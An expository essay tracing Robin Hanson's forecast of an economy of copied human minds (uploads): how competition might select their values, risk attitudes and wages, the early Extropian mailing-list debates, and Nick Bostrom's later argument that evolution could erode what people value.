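Hanson wrote that once sorting is over, further change depends on how fast values can drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. A copy of Cleo who spends ten years in a lonely office may become less bothered by loneliness than Cleo was, and every copy later made from that copy starts out with the same change.

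The argument changes a great deal depending on which of these is at work. Suppose someone copied the tallest man in a country until nearly everybody was one of his copies. The average height would jump, but nobody would be taller than the original man. Sorting by values has the same limit. Chu and colleagues note that in models of asexual reproduction all descendants except mutants are clones, and exact copying produces no mutants. However long sorting went on, the most common upload would still have the motives of a particular human who once had friends and a job.

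Sorting alone therefore narrows the range of human motives without taking anyone outside it. This could still be a serious loss. If Cleo has no ear for music, hardly anyone in the new population will enjoy a concert, even though music never affected anyone's wage. Her sense of humour and her affection for her friends would also spread by accident. The loss is reversible as long as somebody keeps the scans of Ann, Ben and the rest.

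Drift can change values further than selection among the original volunteers can, because it supplies new variation. Suppose Cleo will accept 5 a year after costs, and after ten years her copies will accept between 4 and 6. Lenders fund the copies that will accept 4. Ten years later, the descendants of those copies will accept between 3 and 5, and lenders again fund those that will accept the least. After enough repetitions, the population could include people unlike anyone who ever volunteered for a scan.

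If uploads wear out with age, as Hanson guessed, that puts a limit on drift. A family that goes back to a young backup loses whatever drift came later, so each line of descent would have only a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience in which to change. (At 260 times human speed, a thousand years of experience would still fit into about four calendar years.)

Deliberate modification might avoid the limit. Hanson pointed out that people could try a thousand crude treatments, such as drugs or even torture, on a thousand copies of one mind, keep the most useful result and begin again from there. He did not advocate this, but he thought that somebody would do it if it worked. He hoped that ordinary human values were varied enough to make it unnecessary, and remarked that identical twins who live together differ more than twins reared apart. By analogy, a member of a million-copy family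 might try very hard to be different. He gave no source for the claim about twins, and a copy's wish to be different could as easily change its hobbies as lead it to accept lower wages.

The early part of Hanson's forecast therefore requires little more than the differences among living people. The character of uploads after many more rounds of competition depends on how far experience can change an adult, which the essay does not estimate.

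### What the surviving lineages would want

Hanson expected selection over many rounds to favour whatever produced the most long-term wealth for buying new copies. Uploads can buy copies of themselves, so the lineage that earns the best long-run return can eventually afford the most members. Its investments include leisure as well as new copies and skills.

Nobody has to pursue this goal consciously. Hanson later wrote in *On Evolved Values* (2021) that evolved values need only be "roughly behaviorally-equivalent" to wanting many descendants, and only in the environment where they were selected. A lawyer who loves drafting contracts and dislikes waste might do as well as one who constantly thinks about her clan's wealth.

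Leisure would survive where it raises total output. For a copy who works seven days a week, a day off is worth taking if the rest raises her output on the other six days by more than a sixth. A second day off has to raise her output on the remaining five days by more than a further fifth. Hanson expected uploads to give up "frills" that do not contribute proportionately to long-term productivity, but he said he did not expect them to become as poor as possible.

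He also thought that uploads who copied themselves recklessly, just because they liked having lots of copies, would lose out in the end. Suppose two families each have 200 to spend (the figures are again illustrative). The reckless family buys 20 untrained copies at 10 each. Each copy saves 1 a year, which it spends on more copies, so the family grows by 10 per cent a year. The careful family spends 20 on each copy, half of it on training, and gets only 10 copies. Each of them saves 3 a year, so the family grows by 15 per cent a year. After 16 years the careful family has caught up in numbers, and after 50 it has more than four times as many members as the reckless one.

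However, the reckless family is ahead for the first 15 years. If somebody ended the upload era in that time by writing a cheap human-level AI, the reckless copiers would still be ahead. Hanson thought the era might last a long time as the uploads experienced it.

Uploads who were too reluctant to copy themselves would also lose out, holding a shrinking share of both the wealth and the population. Hanson told readers who felt this reluctance to get used to the idea of leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage".

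Hanson expected few children. Early on, nobody would know how to build a baby's brain from scratch or model how a scanned child's brain develops. Even with better technology, a child would usually be a poor investment compared with an adult, who could start work at once. Adults could offer new perspectives too. Hanson thought the desire for children might be the hardest human value to change, but lenders could avoid some of that difficulty by starting with the many capable people who already want no children.

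In his 1994 essay, Hanson described people "who value life even when life is hard", which could include a cheerful person who has lived on very little and would still rather exist than not. He advised would-be uploads to ask how much they valued life when it was "hard and alien", whether they could quickly learn new skills, and whether they got along with people like themselves. None of these traits rules out jokes or love affairs. Uploads were later often pictured as drones who think about nothing but work. Hanson's long-run forecast gives that picture more support, because people who take only the holidays that pay for themselves would seem grim to most people today. But he did not go on to predict minds without play or consciousness in this essay, a possibility that the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered later.

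### Death and shared risks

Suppose it costs 10 to make a copy and send her to try a business idea. She has a one in five chance of earning 100. Otherwise she runs out of money and is evicted from her brain and body. The average return is 20, twice the cost, but many people would refuse because they regard the eviction as a death. Hanson imagined others who would see it as like being too drunk to remember a party, because they would lose only what had happened since the last copy. A family with this attitude could spend 10,000 on a thousand such ideas and get back about 20,000 on average, so he expected the attitude to spread.

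The comparison with a party fits a copy who has existed for an afternoon, but it is much less convincing for one who has spent ten years on the business and made friends there. Even if the attitude spread, that would not show it is correct, because people who wrongly thought eviction harmless would make just as much money as if they were right.

A lineage can survive the loss of individual copies because others remain. Growiec and Prettner (2025) find something similar in a model of ordinary human families, where reproduction can partly or fully hedge against an individual's death, but nothing can hedge against extinction. The important distinction is therefore between risks that fall on copies separately and risks that fall on the whole lineage at once.

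For example, suppose a gamble is equally likely to triple a copy's wealth or cut it to a fifth. The average result is (3 + 0.2) / 2 = 1.6 times the stake. If a thousand copies with one unit of wealth each take the gamble separately, about 500 end up with 3 units and 500 with 0.2, for a total of about 1,600. If the winners spend their gains on new copies, the lineage can take 1,600 gambles in the next round and keeps growing by about 60 per cent a round.

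Now suppose one coin toss decides the result for all of them. The average for a single round is still 1.6. But over a long run the lineage will typically have about as many losses as wins, and each pair of a win and a loss leaves it with 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 of what it had.

| After 20 rounds | Separate gambles | One shared gamble per round |
|---|---|---|
| Average wealth, as a multiple of the start | about 12,000 | about 12,000 |
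| Typical wealth, as a multiple of the start | about 12,000 | about 0.006 |
| Chance of having gained | almost certain | about 1 in 4 |

After 100 rounds of shared risk, the chance of having gained is about 3 per cent. A few very lucky runs keep the average high. Heller and Nehama trace the general result, that separate risks allow faster long-run growth than shared ones, to Lewontin and Cohen's 1969 work.

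A lineage that judged shared risks by the average logarithm of its wealth would refuse this gamble, because (ln 3 + ln 0.2) / 2 is about −0.26. In 1997, Hanson expected evolved creatures to have very little aversion to separate risks and a strong, logarithmic aversion to shared ones. He thought this might explain why people worry less about car accidents than about war or plague.

In a footnote to his 1994 essay, Hanson had supposed that evolution favours values that are roughly risk-neutral over the long term, ranking outcomes by average final wealth, up to nearly the total wealth of the world. He thought this implied roughly logarithmic values over short independent periods. The inference does not hold as he wrote it. If the tosses are independent and a lineage cares only about its average final wealth, it should take the shared gamble every time, because the average grows by 60 per cent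 a round. The ceiling at total world wealth makes little difference to a small lineage, which is far below it.

Hanson defended the logarithmic claim again in a later blog post, *Evolved Desires*, and a commenter called Wei offered a counterexample. Everyone in a population shares the same luck, and in each of 3,000 periods each creature can have either 100 offspring for certain or an equal chance of 1 or 1,000. The safe choice is better on a logarithmic scale, but the risky one produces a far larger population on average. Wei accepted that the risky population would still very probably end up smaller. That supports Hanson's forecast on different grounds, because cautious lineages are likely to be the ones that remain numerous, whether or not caution maximises anything they care about.

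Carl Shulman raised a different objection, which Hanson quoted in the post: a lineage with a 1 per cent chance of controlling all the resources within reach should value that chance at 1 per cent of the value of controlling them all. Hanson replied that a battle for the solar system would be only one of many occasions on which a lineage might die out, and that no creature could have evolved a special attitude to the last of them. This is a good answer about instincts, but an upload who knew that a contest was the final one could still reach Shulman's conclusion by reasoning.

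Wei also doubted that many risks are fully shared, because a growing population can spread to different places and live in different ways. Hanson answered that one can split any risk into a shared part and a separate part. For copy families the shared part might be unusually large. A million copied contract lawyers with the same education would all suffer from the same change in the law, and a mistake that tempts one would probably tempt the others. With the values Hanson predicted, a family would then worry little about losing a single copy but quite a lot about anything that could hit every copy.

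### Could culture resist?

People get their values from friends, teachers and books as well as from their parents, and a preference for small families can spread by conversation faster than large families can spread by birth. Writers on cultural evolution call such ideas memes when they treat them as reproducing by passing from mind to mind. An upload culture that admired long holidays and disapproved of mass copying might seem able to resist selection in the same way.

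Hanson replied that people differ in how readily they accept values from outside the family, and can pass this readiness on through genes or upbringing. Those who are easily persuaded to have few descendants will leave few, so in the long run the population should consist of people who are hard to persuade. Rogers considered a similar reply, that people tend to learn what selection would have favoured anyway, and thought it only partly right. He accepted that a model of natural selection predicts less well where culture matters, though perhaps not much less.

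For ordinary humans, the reply is sound only over very long periods. An idea that lowers the birth rate can spread across the world in a few years, while resistance to it builds up over generations, and by then people may be adopting another such idea. Hanson now gives culture a larger role. His personal page, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists cultural drift among his recent subjects and describes it as the underlying cause of the worldwide fall in fertility. On his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, he warns that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find gentler ways to drive cultural adaptation than "mass death and fragmentation".

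Hanson thought memes would influence values even less among uploads than among humans, because copying passes on values so reliably. Copying does preserve values at first, but copies go on talking to other people afterwards, and they may be easier to convert in large numbers than humans are. An argument that persuades one copy of a worker to take Fridays off will probably persuade most of the others, and fast minds could spread it in an afternoon.

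But her lenders, unlike human parents, could go back to a backup from before she heard the argument and pay for copies of that Cleo instead. The converts would earn less and make fewer copies, and their friends would have to persuade each new batch from the beginning. Hanson's reply therefore works well against a culture that relies on persuasion alone, but is much weaker against one whose members control the lending or have passed a law limiting how many copies anyone may make.

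## First responses and formal follow-ups, 1994–2001

Hanson discussed his argument with other Extropians before he published it. He thanked twelve people for comments on drafts, among them Vinge, Moravec, Max More, the cryptographer Hal Finney, and Nick Szabo, who wrote about digital contracts. He thanked ten more for earlier discussions. David Friedman seems to have been the only economist among the twenty-two.

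Hardly any dated message from 1993 to 1996 responds to Hanson's claims about values. Some responses may be missing because the Extropians kept their early mailing list private, a policy one member complained about in *History/archive of list* in August 1996. By then a newer list had a public archive, which is the source of most of the surviving discussion. The newer list's members argued far more about wages, hardware and politics than about what uploads would want.

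### Moravec's reply and the early list

Two years before the essay, Hanson tried to make uploading seem less strange. In the newsgroup post *Lillipution Uploads* (Hanson 1992), he wrote that the idea repelled many people partly because the usual descriptions were so alien, with people turned into abstract software in arbitrary virtual worlds. He proposed giving uploads tiny bodies instead.

By the summer of 1993 Hanson had turned to economics. He complained on the list that Moravec, like nearly all futurists, was sloppier in economics and political science than in physics. Moravec replied in the *Extropians Digest* for 27 July 1993 that professional economists disagree radically even though human nature stays constant, and asked "how much can we trust professional opinions when we propose changing human nature".

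This is a good objection to Hanson's essay of the following winter. Economists learn how people save and work by observing people alive now, and Hanson predicted that a different sort of person would take over. He answered in the essay by deriving the new tastes from selection, following Hansson and Stuart. That makes the forecast possible, but it relies heavily on a theory that economists had hardly tested even on humans.

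Moravec also objected to Hanson's formula for leisure. Hanson had asked why anyone in high demand would work more than she wanted to. Moravec replied that others would raise the reward until she gave in, as had happened to doctors and engineers he knew. The formula allows for this. If a woman who normally takes half her time off is offered a job that requires nine-tenths of her time, she should accept if it pays more than five times her usual income.

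Hanson and Moravec also disagreed about inequality. Hanson thought that people who had diversified their wealth beyond their own labour need not lose much if machines became more productive. Moravec asked what would happen to relatives with no talent for investing, or to anyone whose investments fell to zero when their labour was worth almost nothing.

The later list messages are mostly about other things. In September 1996 a member suggested that computer hardware would give a superintelligence a natural discount rate, meaning a fixed degree of impatience. Hanson saw no reason to think so. He also doubted that such a mind would understand itself better than people understand themselves, or improve much if it did. The exchange touches on values because the essay had treated patience as a product of selection, but nobody connected the discussion to that argument.

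YakWaxx's *The Upload Economy* (1997) came closer to Hanson's argument without mentioning him. In this sketch everyone copies themselves, so self-copying gives nobody an advantage. The winners are those whom others also want to copy, perhaps for a sense of humour or a grasp of quantum theory. Buyers might take only the parts they liked and paste them into themselves. Selection would then favour charm as well as cheap labour, and act on traits instead of whole people.

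When members did discuss Hanson's forecast, they usually discussed wages. In July 1998 one member listed possible forms of upload hardware, from a good 2025 PC to brains the size of grains of sand. Hanson replied that these details would affect the hardware's size, the initial number of uploads and perhaps their speed, but not his prediction of subsistence wages.

### Predicting minds that nobody understands

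In September 1998 Hanson organised a discussion on the list about Vinge's idea of a singularity, the point after which minds greater than human ones would make the future very hard to foresee. Several members compared people trying to understand such minds with insects trying to understand people. Finney thought the comparison was less discouraging than it looked, because insects predict human behaviour quite successfully in the few respects that matter to them. A butterfly knows nothing of human thought, but it avoids large animals, including people, and so escapes some of those who would catch it. Lice and cockroaches do well among humans. Finney suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection might similarly help people predict some of the behaviour of minds far beyond their own.

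Selection would have only a limited influence on values. It can favor crude responses, such as when a butterfly that flees from everything large also flees from the gardener who planted the flowers. We may be able to predict from selection that the surviving lineages will be good at surviving, and roughly how they will treat risk, but we can predict much less about whether they will have friends or care about music, which most people would ask about.

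Vinge's main difficulty was with identity. He imagined processes as capable as a person starting, merging and disappearing, as processes in distributed computer systems do. It would then be hard to say who had survived. Hanson's argument requires something that persists and resembles what it came from, and in Vinge's world that might be a skill or a habit instead of a person. John Clark, another member, argued that an artificial mind could pass on whatever it learned, so it would evolve much faster than animals do. Hanson agreed, other things being equal, but wanted to know how much faster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was already writing about artificial intelligence, posted a parody in the style of the King James Bible in which each expert sees the singularity in the terms of his own field. The economist in it finds that the singularity will proceed at a rapid but knowable pace.

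This has little bearing on the first uploads. Vinge himself wrote that a mind that only ran faster would not become much greater within itself. Finney's insect example is unnecessary in that case, because the minds would be human.

In a message of May 2000, Hanson copied out a passage by Moravec that he especially liked, on what happens to beings that never die. Moravec wrote that in the long run "survival requires change in directions not of your own choosing". He argued that competitors keep raising the standard, so an immortal can keep only a limited continuity with its former self, and its heritage slowly wears away. He concluded that it ultimately makes no difference whether machines continue alone or together with copies of people, since the universe would shape both into the same thing. Moravec's argument goes further than Hanson's essay, which derived most of its early effects from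 human beings as they are. It also depends on unlimited time and unending competition, and Moravec gave no estimate of how long that heritage would take to wear away.

### Corporate uploads take over

The longest surviving argument over Hanson's forecast ran for about a week in July 2000. His main opponent was Robert Bradbury, who was interested in nanotechnology and life extension. Bradbury distinguished "copyloads", made by scanning a brain and running the result, from "evoloads", people who gradually move their own minds into machines without being destroyed. He expected most people to prefer becoming evoloads.

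In *Corporate Uploads Take Over*, Hanson (2000) expected most of the first uploads to be corporate projects, which would give them a head start in filling the available jobs. He assumed that hardware and the software that translates a brain into an efficient program would become cheap enough to run uploads for less than the going wage. He also assumed this would happen while human labour was still valuable, and well before most individuals could afford to upload themselves non-destructively. The day before, Hanson had repeated that copies of the first few dozen uploads might take nearly all the jobs, though he accepted that AI might take them before any upload did.

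Bradbury's first doubts were about who would own the hardware and whether an upload would have rights or be a slave. He expected the first machine to fill a room, and thought it would take 10 to 15 years for the cost of running an upload to fall below a person's yearly food budget. In one of the few remarks about motives in these messages, he said that an upload would have ordinary human desires, so it might earn a fortune writing software and spend it all on an interface that felt like a nice massage.

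Hanson answered, in effect, that a company would scan somebody else. He wrote that "the meek may well inherit the earth". A firm that spent a billion dollars hoping to sell billions of copies would want someone smart and tough. Many people are both, so it would also look for someone meek, who could live modestly, do the job without drawing attention and accept being switched off.

This message has more about the selection of values than any other in the thread, and it changes the 1994 argument. In the essay, the contract lawyer decides whether she wants a copy, and competition favors the people who will accept the least. In the message, a company chooses one person before any copying starts, partly for how she will seem to customers. A hard bargainer who values life on very little would do well under the essay's assumptions but might not pass the company's interview. Hanson wasn't recommending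 this, and he remarked that it might not be right, but that people can be remarkably blind when it suits them.

#### Cost and timing

Most of Bradbury's objections concerned delay. Bradbury guessed that a serious project might cost a billion dollars, ten times the budget of IBM's Blue Gene supercomputer, and pointed out that the National Ignition Facility, a large American laser project, had gone billions of dollars over budget. Bradbury also argued that uploads would have to compete with humans whose brains were linked directly to computers. Hanson replied that nearly anything that makes humans more productive would also make uploads more productive, and told Bradbury to question the premise or the inference, or accept the conclusion.

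Bradbury then asked whether the price of hardware would fall faster than the price of human labour. He expected nanotechnology to lower the cost of living and, with it, the cost of labour. This baffled Hanson, who saw no reason for wages to fall faster than computer costs without uploads or AI, since wages had risen for centuries while computer costs had fallen for decades. Bradbury's inference holds in a Malthusian economy, but it would take uploads to bring that economy back.

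Bradbury had a more technical reason to expect high prices. He thought massively parallel computers would stay a specialist product because programmers find parallelism hard, and he contrasted the small market for simulating proteins with the large one for games. Another member, Emlyn, thought hardware was heading towards parallelism anyway. Emlyn was right, in large part because games created a mass market for parallel graphics chips.

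#### Would customers pay for real people?

Bradbury suggested that environmentalists could weaken demand for uploads by persuading people that services from "real" people are better. Hanson called this crazy. He asked why, if it were that easy, campaigners didn't solve other problems by persuading everyone to prefer goods made by third-world or disabled workers. He said preaching might change things a little, but not when a human costs $50,000 a year and an upload $500.

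At those prices he is surely right about most work, since a client would have to value having a human do it at $49,500 a year. But the $500 figure is Hanson's assumption, and it already presupposes that hardware will be cheap. If an upload cost $40,000, a campaign for human lawyers could do rather well.

Bradbury also wondered what use 15,000 copies of one accountant would be, and argued that if a firm copied a scriptwriter 3,000 times, it would soon need 3,000 directors, and the glut would make each copy less valuable. Hanson answered that rapid change would reward adaptable workers, and said he did not see the relevance of Bradbury's point. But it is relevant, because a glut of copies is how Hanson's theory drives wages down. A company that expected a glut might not spend a billion dollars on the first scan, since it would have to earn the money back before rivals arrived or keep the number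 of copies low.

The preference for gradual uploading raises a different problem. Bradbury imagined investors putting $1 billion into copyloads and $10 billion into evoloads, or gradual uploads, and thought Hanson's statement would then be false. Hanson replied that this required an unrealistically sudden fall in the price of gradual uploading. If Bradbury was right and millions of people uploaded themselves at about the same time, the first few dozen would lose their advantage, which would be fairer. But a few million people would include someone willing to work for less than anyone in a group of a few dozen, so wages could end up lower and the dominant values more unusual.

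Finney expected voters to stop the process, since people who dislike losing jobs to immigrants would fear uploads far more. Hanson said many scenarios were plausible because so little was known at that stage. He thought much would depend on how widely people had spread their investments, and on how hard other nations would try to stop a nation that was getting rich from uploads.

### Would the copies be glad of it?

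On 15 July Finney reread the essay and questioned Hanson's claim that highly copied uploads would have no reason to regret their poverty, since they had chosen it. Finney pointed out that each upload might prefer a thousand copies earning a million dollars each to a million copies earning a thousand dollars each, but could still rationally decide to make one or two more copies of itself. Together, these decisions would lead the uploads to the outcome they liked less.

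In Finney's example, the uploads earn a billion dollars in total with or without the extra copies, but with them, customers get a thousand times as much work for the same money. Hanson answered that the uploads' loss is what economists call a pecuniary externality, a loss that reaches people only through prices. In a competitive market, buyers gain what sellers lose, so there is no net loss. He said he was simply applying the existing economics of population, and that people who argue against having more children usually have to assume that wealth per head is what matters.

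His reply shows that the total gain is real. It doesn't show that the copies prefer the result, which was Finney's point.

Finney also asked what would happen if the political system counted the welfare of uploads equally and gave them a share of the redistribution. Hanson said that some redistribution would leave every creature better off. In the earlier example, a country's workforce grows from one million to eight million, and the country has 290 million to share out after paying for the copies' hardware. Equal shares would give everyone about 36, making the original people, who used to have 90 each, much poorer. But the country could instead give each original person 100 and have about 27 left for each copy. The copies would then be "better off" only compared with never having existed. By that standard, 27 is enough for copies of Cleo, who needs 5, but not for copies of Ben, who wanted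 30.

Bradbury asked why anyone would let their skills be copied if they would then have to compete with the copies. Hanson conceded that some groups lose from competition, and that governments usually do not arrange the transfers that could compensate them. A member called xgl was less worried, and thought falling wages were "at best a phase and at worst a non-issue", because every mind that produces more than it consumes must make people wealthier on average. That doesn't follow if the average includes the new minds.

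A member called Brown disputed the technical premise. Brown (2000), in *Upload Economics*, expected that people would have to untangle the brain's inefficient complexity before they could build an efficient replacement that behaved the same way. If so, Hanson could not assume both cheap uploads and ignorance of how minds work. Brown also thought the technology for modifying minds would arrive at almost the same time as uploading. Hanson objected that by this reasoning nobody could discuss any future technology, because another one might always come first.

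That is a reasonable rule for discussion, but Brown's point matters more for values than for wages. If engineers can edit motives soon after the first uploads, the most common values need not be those of any human volunteer. Competition could start selecting among edited minds before it had finished selecting among unedited ones.

### The growth model

Brown also objected that Hanson had counted uploads only as workers. He argued that they would be customers too, and that their spending should hold wages up. Hanson referred him to *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* and said that fully including this spending does not change the result.

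Hanson used a standard exogenous growth model, in which technical progress comes from outside the model. Machines complement labour when they get better at jobs they already do, which makes people in other jobs more productive, and substitute for labour when they take over jobs that people used to do. At first, computers are expensive and do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage, so wages rise as computers improve. Later they do most jobs, and wages can fall as fast as computer prices.

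Suppose, with invented numbers, that it takes 1 unit of hardware to replace a bookkeeper, 100 to replace a driver and 10,000 to replace a lawyer.

| Yearly cost of one unit | Machine bookkeeper | Machine driver | Machine lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000 | $100,000 | $10 million |
| $100 | $100 | $10,000 | $1 million |
| $5 | $5 | $500 | $50,000 |
| $0.05 | $0.05 | $5 | $500 |

When hardware costs $1,000 a unit, bookkeepers lose their jobs but can drive or practise law, and cheap bookkeeping makes both trades more productive. At $100, drivers also have to change trades. At $5, a human lawyer cannot charge more than $50,000 and has no better-protected trade to move to. From then on, her wage halves whenever the price of hardware halves. If the price halves every two years, her pay falls from $50,000 to $500 in about thirteen years.

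Spending by the new minds increases total sales but does not prevent this, because someone will order another worker as long as a factory can supply one for less than the going wage.

The model supports only the first half of Hanson's argument, that wages would fall. They fall because minds become cheap to make, regardless of what those minds want. No one in the model becomes more patient or less interested in leisure, and no family of copies displaces another.

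### Burning the cosmic commons

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson formally analysed the selection of behaviour in a different setting, the colonisation of the stars. He argued that if nothing travels faster than light, selection may eventually determine how colonists at the frontier behave, whatever the first colonists wanted. Their behaviour might then be predictable even though nobody knows what technology or tastes advanced civilisations would have.

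In the model, colonists arrive at an oasis (a place with usable resources), build up their strength, and launch "seeds" towards other oases. They can differ in how long they stay, how many seeds they launch, and how fast and far the seeds fly. Hanson made only weak assumptions about the technology, but the model requires that colonists pass their habits on to the colonies they start and that nobody can restrain them.

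An example with invented numbers shows how this selection works. Oases lie 10 light-years apart, and ships take 100 years to travel between them. One group of colonists stays at each oasis for 300 years, building concert halls as well as ships, and so advances 10 light-years every 400 years. Another group puts everything into ships and leaves after 100 years, advancing 10 light-years every 200 years. After 40,000 years, the slower group is 1,000 light-years from home and the faster group is 2,000. The faster group has reached every new oasis first, so everyone at the frontier descends from it.

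Selection at the frontier favours colonists who spend all they have on further colonising, however many people preferred concert halls at the start. These colonists have little reason to leave resources for later arrivals, which explains the title. A government that changed its mind later could not catch the ships that had already left.

The result applies only to the frontier. Behind it, the oases are full and colonies have nowhere to send more ships, and in Hanson's model behaviour changes as space becomes crowded. Settled colonies might build concert halls again if their people still wanted them after generations without any. Hanson also used the model to explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations. It predicts isolated oases like ours amid large quiet regions full of unused resources.

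Copying uploads can work as a selection process wherever someone will pay for the hardware, even without empty space to expand into. But an employer has to find the copies useful, which sets some limits on what they can be like. Frontier colonists have no employer, so they don't face those limits. Bostrom later used the model in his own argument about what evolution might remove.

### Why economists stayed away

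The essay found most of its readers outside economics. The 1995 *Observer* article called Hanson chief among the magazine's thinkers and mentioned his theories about uploading. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's website republished the essay in June 2001. Broderick (2004) discussed the forecast in *Racing toward the spike* and quoted Hanson on wages, including the advice that an upload who limited her copying might turn a nest egg into "fabulous wealth" for a few descendants. His one doubt, close to Brown's, was that the forecast assumes uploads would value staying the same person, when they might prefer to rewrite themselves or link their minds together.

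Academic economists largely ignored the subject. According to Hanson, they regarded it as science fiction, and people advised him that working on it would hurt his career. He himself listed the essay on a web page called *The Economics of Science Fiction*.

Another reason may have been that a trivial application of known theory to a machine nobody has built is hard to publish in an economics journal. Hanson told Finney that applying the economics of population to uploads was trivial, though he meant that as grounds for confidence.

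## Bostrom's case that evolution could remove what people value, 2001–2004

Hanson had forecast what uploads would earn and come to want. Economists did not take up his forecast, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether a world under that kind of competition would still contain anything worth having. He thought it might not, and he put this possibility in the same class of disasters as human extinction.

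### The evolutionary whimper

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By the second part of this definition, a future can be rich, peaceful and full of busy minds and still count as a catastrophe if it falls far enough short of what it could have been.

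Bostrom divided existential risks into four groups, naming two after T. S. Eliot's lines about how the world ends. A bang is a sudden extinction. In a crunch, human life goes on but never develops into a far more advanced "posthuman" civilisation. In a shriek, such a civilisation arises but realises only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, it arises and then evolves, gradually and irrevocably, until the things people value have disappeared or survive only to a tiny degree.

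Apart from a catch-all entry, Bostrom listed two whimpers. One was defeat by an alien civilisation, which he was willing to leave to later generations. The other was evolution that erodes humanity's potential "or even our core values". He wanted long-term planners to take the evolutionary risk seriously, even though the erosion might take a very long time, because choices made fairly soon could put civilisation on an irreversible track. He thought a race to colonise space could have the same effect, and cited Hanson's model of colonists who spend everything on further colonising.

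Bostrom cited Hanson's essay on uploads elsewhere, under "shrieks," in a scenario where one upload makes itself more and more intelligent and then imposes its preferences on everybody else. The range of values also narrows in Hanson's economy, but because clients hire the cheapest lawyer rather than because one mind seizes power.

An appendix outlines the evolutionary whimper in eleven steps, which Bostrom offered as a suggestive story, not a proof. Most of the steps reappear in his later paper. One goes beyond Hanson's picture of families that grow and shrink. Digital minds that can predict some of their own evolution can change themselves right away, before competitors displace them. Suppose an upload sees that lawyers who paint at weekends are losing clients. She might delete her interest in painting before she loses any herself. Values could then disappear much faster than over the 145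 rounds of copying in the earlier calculation, because the painters would not have to die out first.

### Why past progress is weak evidence

A draft of the full argument circulated in May 2001, and Hanson was among those who commented on it. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) used the argument against what he called the Panglossian view, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. On this view, evolution has led from simple cells to conscious, reasoning beings, and culture and technology have continued the improvement, so we can trust these processes to keep going in good directions.

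Bostrom first argued that life's long success on Earth is weak evidence of how well life generally does. If life died out early on 999 of every 1,000 planets where it started, the inhabitants of the remaining planet would still look back on billions of years of success, just as we do. They would see the same thing if life almost always succeeded.

Bostrom then set this point aside, because a trend can hold reliably for a long time and still end. The rest of the paper describes ways evolution could keep producing complex, intelligent organisation while removing everything people care about.

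His conclusion was a modest one. Bostrom said that he was not claiming this would happen, only that nobody has good grounds for confidence that it won't. He saw no strong reason for or against the assumption that such outcomes are where evolution leads by default. That makes his case much easier to defend than Hanson's, which is a forecast. A critic who finds the scenarios far-fetched has not refuted him unless she can also show that they are unlikely. (He had gone a little further in 2002, when he wrote that the evolutionary whimper seemed to have "significant probability". He attached no number to it. The figure of at least 25 per cent in that paper covers all existential risks together.)

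### Minds that outsource themselves

The first of his two scenarios begins with uploads who make many copies of themselves, as in Hanson's essay. Meanwhile, researchers slowly learn to isolate parts of a mind, such as the part that does arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other people's minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and so earn more, which encourages everyone to standardise. Uploads start to buy abilities they used to have themselves.

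Cleo, the cheapest of the three lawyers in the earlier example, costs 10 a year to run and charges 15. Suppose her mind has ten faculties that cost 1 each, and a specialist firm can supply any of them for 0.5 because its module serves many clients. (These numbers are invented.) A copy of Cleo who rents arithmetic from the firm costs only 9.5 to run. She can charge 14.5 and still have 5 left, so she takes clients from copies who do their own arithmetic. The next copy rents language as well.

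| Faculties rented | Yearly running cost | Lowest wage she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 14.5 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 |

Each step is like hiring an accountant, and it is hard to say which one a sensible person should refuse. But by the last row, all that remains of Cleo is a list of goals and a bank account, which a hired executive module manages. Some uploads would prefer to keep their faculties. Bostrom compared them to hobbyists who knit their own cardigans, and expected more efficient uploads to outcompete them over time.

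Bostrom pointed out that people generally assume a corporation has no consciousness beyond that of its staff. Nor do they think that a surgeon who removes a diseased part of a brain harms that part. A network of trading modules might be like a corporation whose staff are not conscious either. The result would be a brilliant and wealthy society that was, in a sense, uninhabited. Bostrom feared a world without "the right kind of machines", meaning conscious ones whose welfare matters. He did not mind machines replacing biological humans, since he saw no fundamental moral difference between neurons and silicon.

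The process could stop short of that if the faculties of one mind fit together too closely to be traded separately. The most efficient bundle might then be about the size of a human mind. For example, a feel for language that developed around one woman's memories might be useless to anyone else. Bostrom accepted this possibility but saw no compelling reason to be confident in it. Human-type minds may be the best design only under the limits of human neurology, which would no longer apply.

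The other is that a network of modules could be conscious in some unfamiliar way. Bostrom argued that human-like minds might lose their place in the economy, then invited the reader to imagine that their replacements had no experiences. That second step depends on what consciousness is and what it does, and Bostrom gave no argument that consciousness is inefficient. Clients pay for contracted work, so competition would keep consciousness only if the work were worse or more expensive without it.

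Bostrom's scenario begins roughly where Hanson's stopped. Hanson had expected the upload era to end once people could split minds into parts, and he found it particularly hard to predict what would come after. Until then, an employer who wants Cleo's legal skill has to take her whole mind, so sorting cannot give the population motives outside the human range. Once employers can buy single faculties, that limit no longer applies.

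### Conscious workers with no time for play

Bostrom's second scenario assumes that everyone stays conscious. He listed things that people enjoy for their own sake and that give human life much of its meaning, among them humour, love, games, art, friendship, parenting and scientific discovery. People have the tastes and abilities for these things because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they may not help in future. Perhaps the fittest worker will do nothing but dull, repetitive, intense work to improve "the eighth decimal" of some measure of output.

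He called beings who remain conscious and keep such interests *eudaemonic agents*, from the Greek word for flourishing.

This is much closer to Hanson, who had predicted that uploads would give up frills that did not pay for themselves. Hanson described this as a change in tastes. Bostrom's main addition is the judgement that it would remove most of the qualities that make life good.

Bostrom also described a more extreme change than Hanson had. Hanson's uploads keep any leisure that raises their output, which is probably quite a lot for an unmodified human mind. A lawyer who never rests or sees friends, for example, will soon draft bad contracts. Unbroken drudgery therefore requires minds that no longer need rest or company, which only deliberate editing or a great deal of value drift could produce. Even without such minds, Hanson's argument implies a milder outcome, in which people keep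 only the recreation that makes them better workers.

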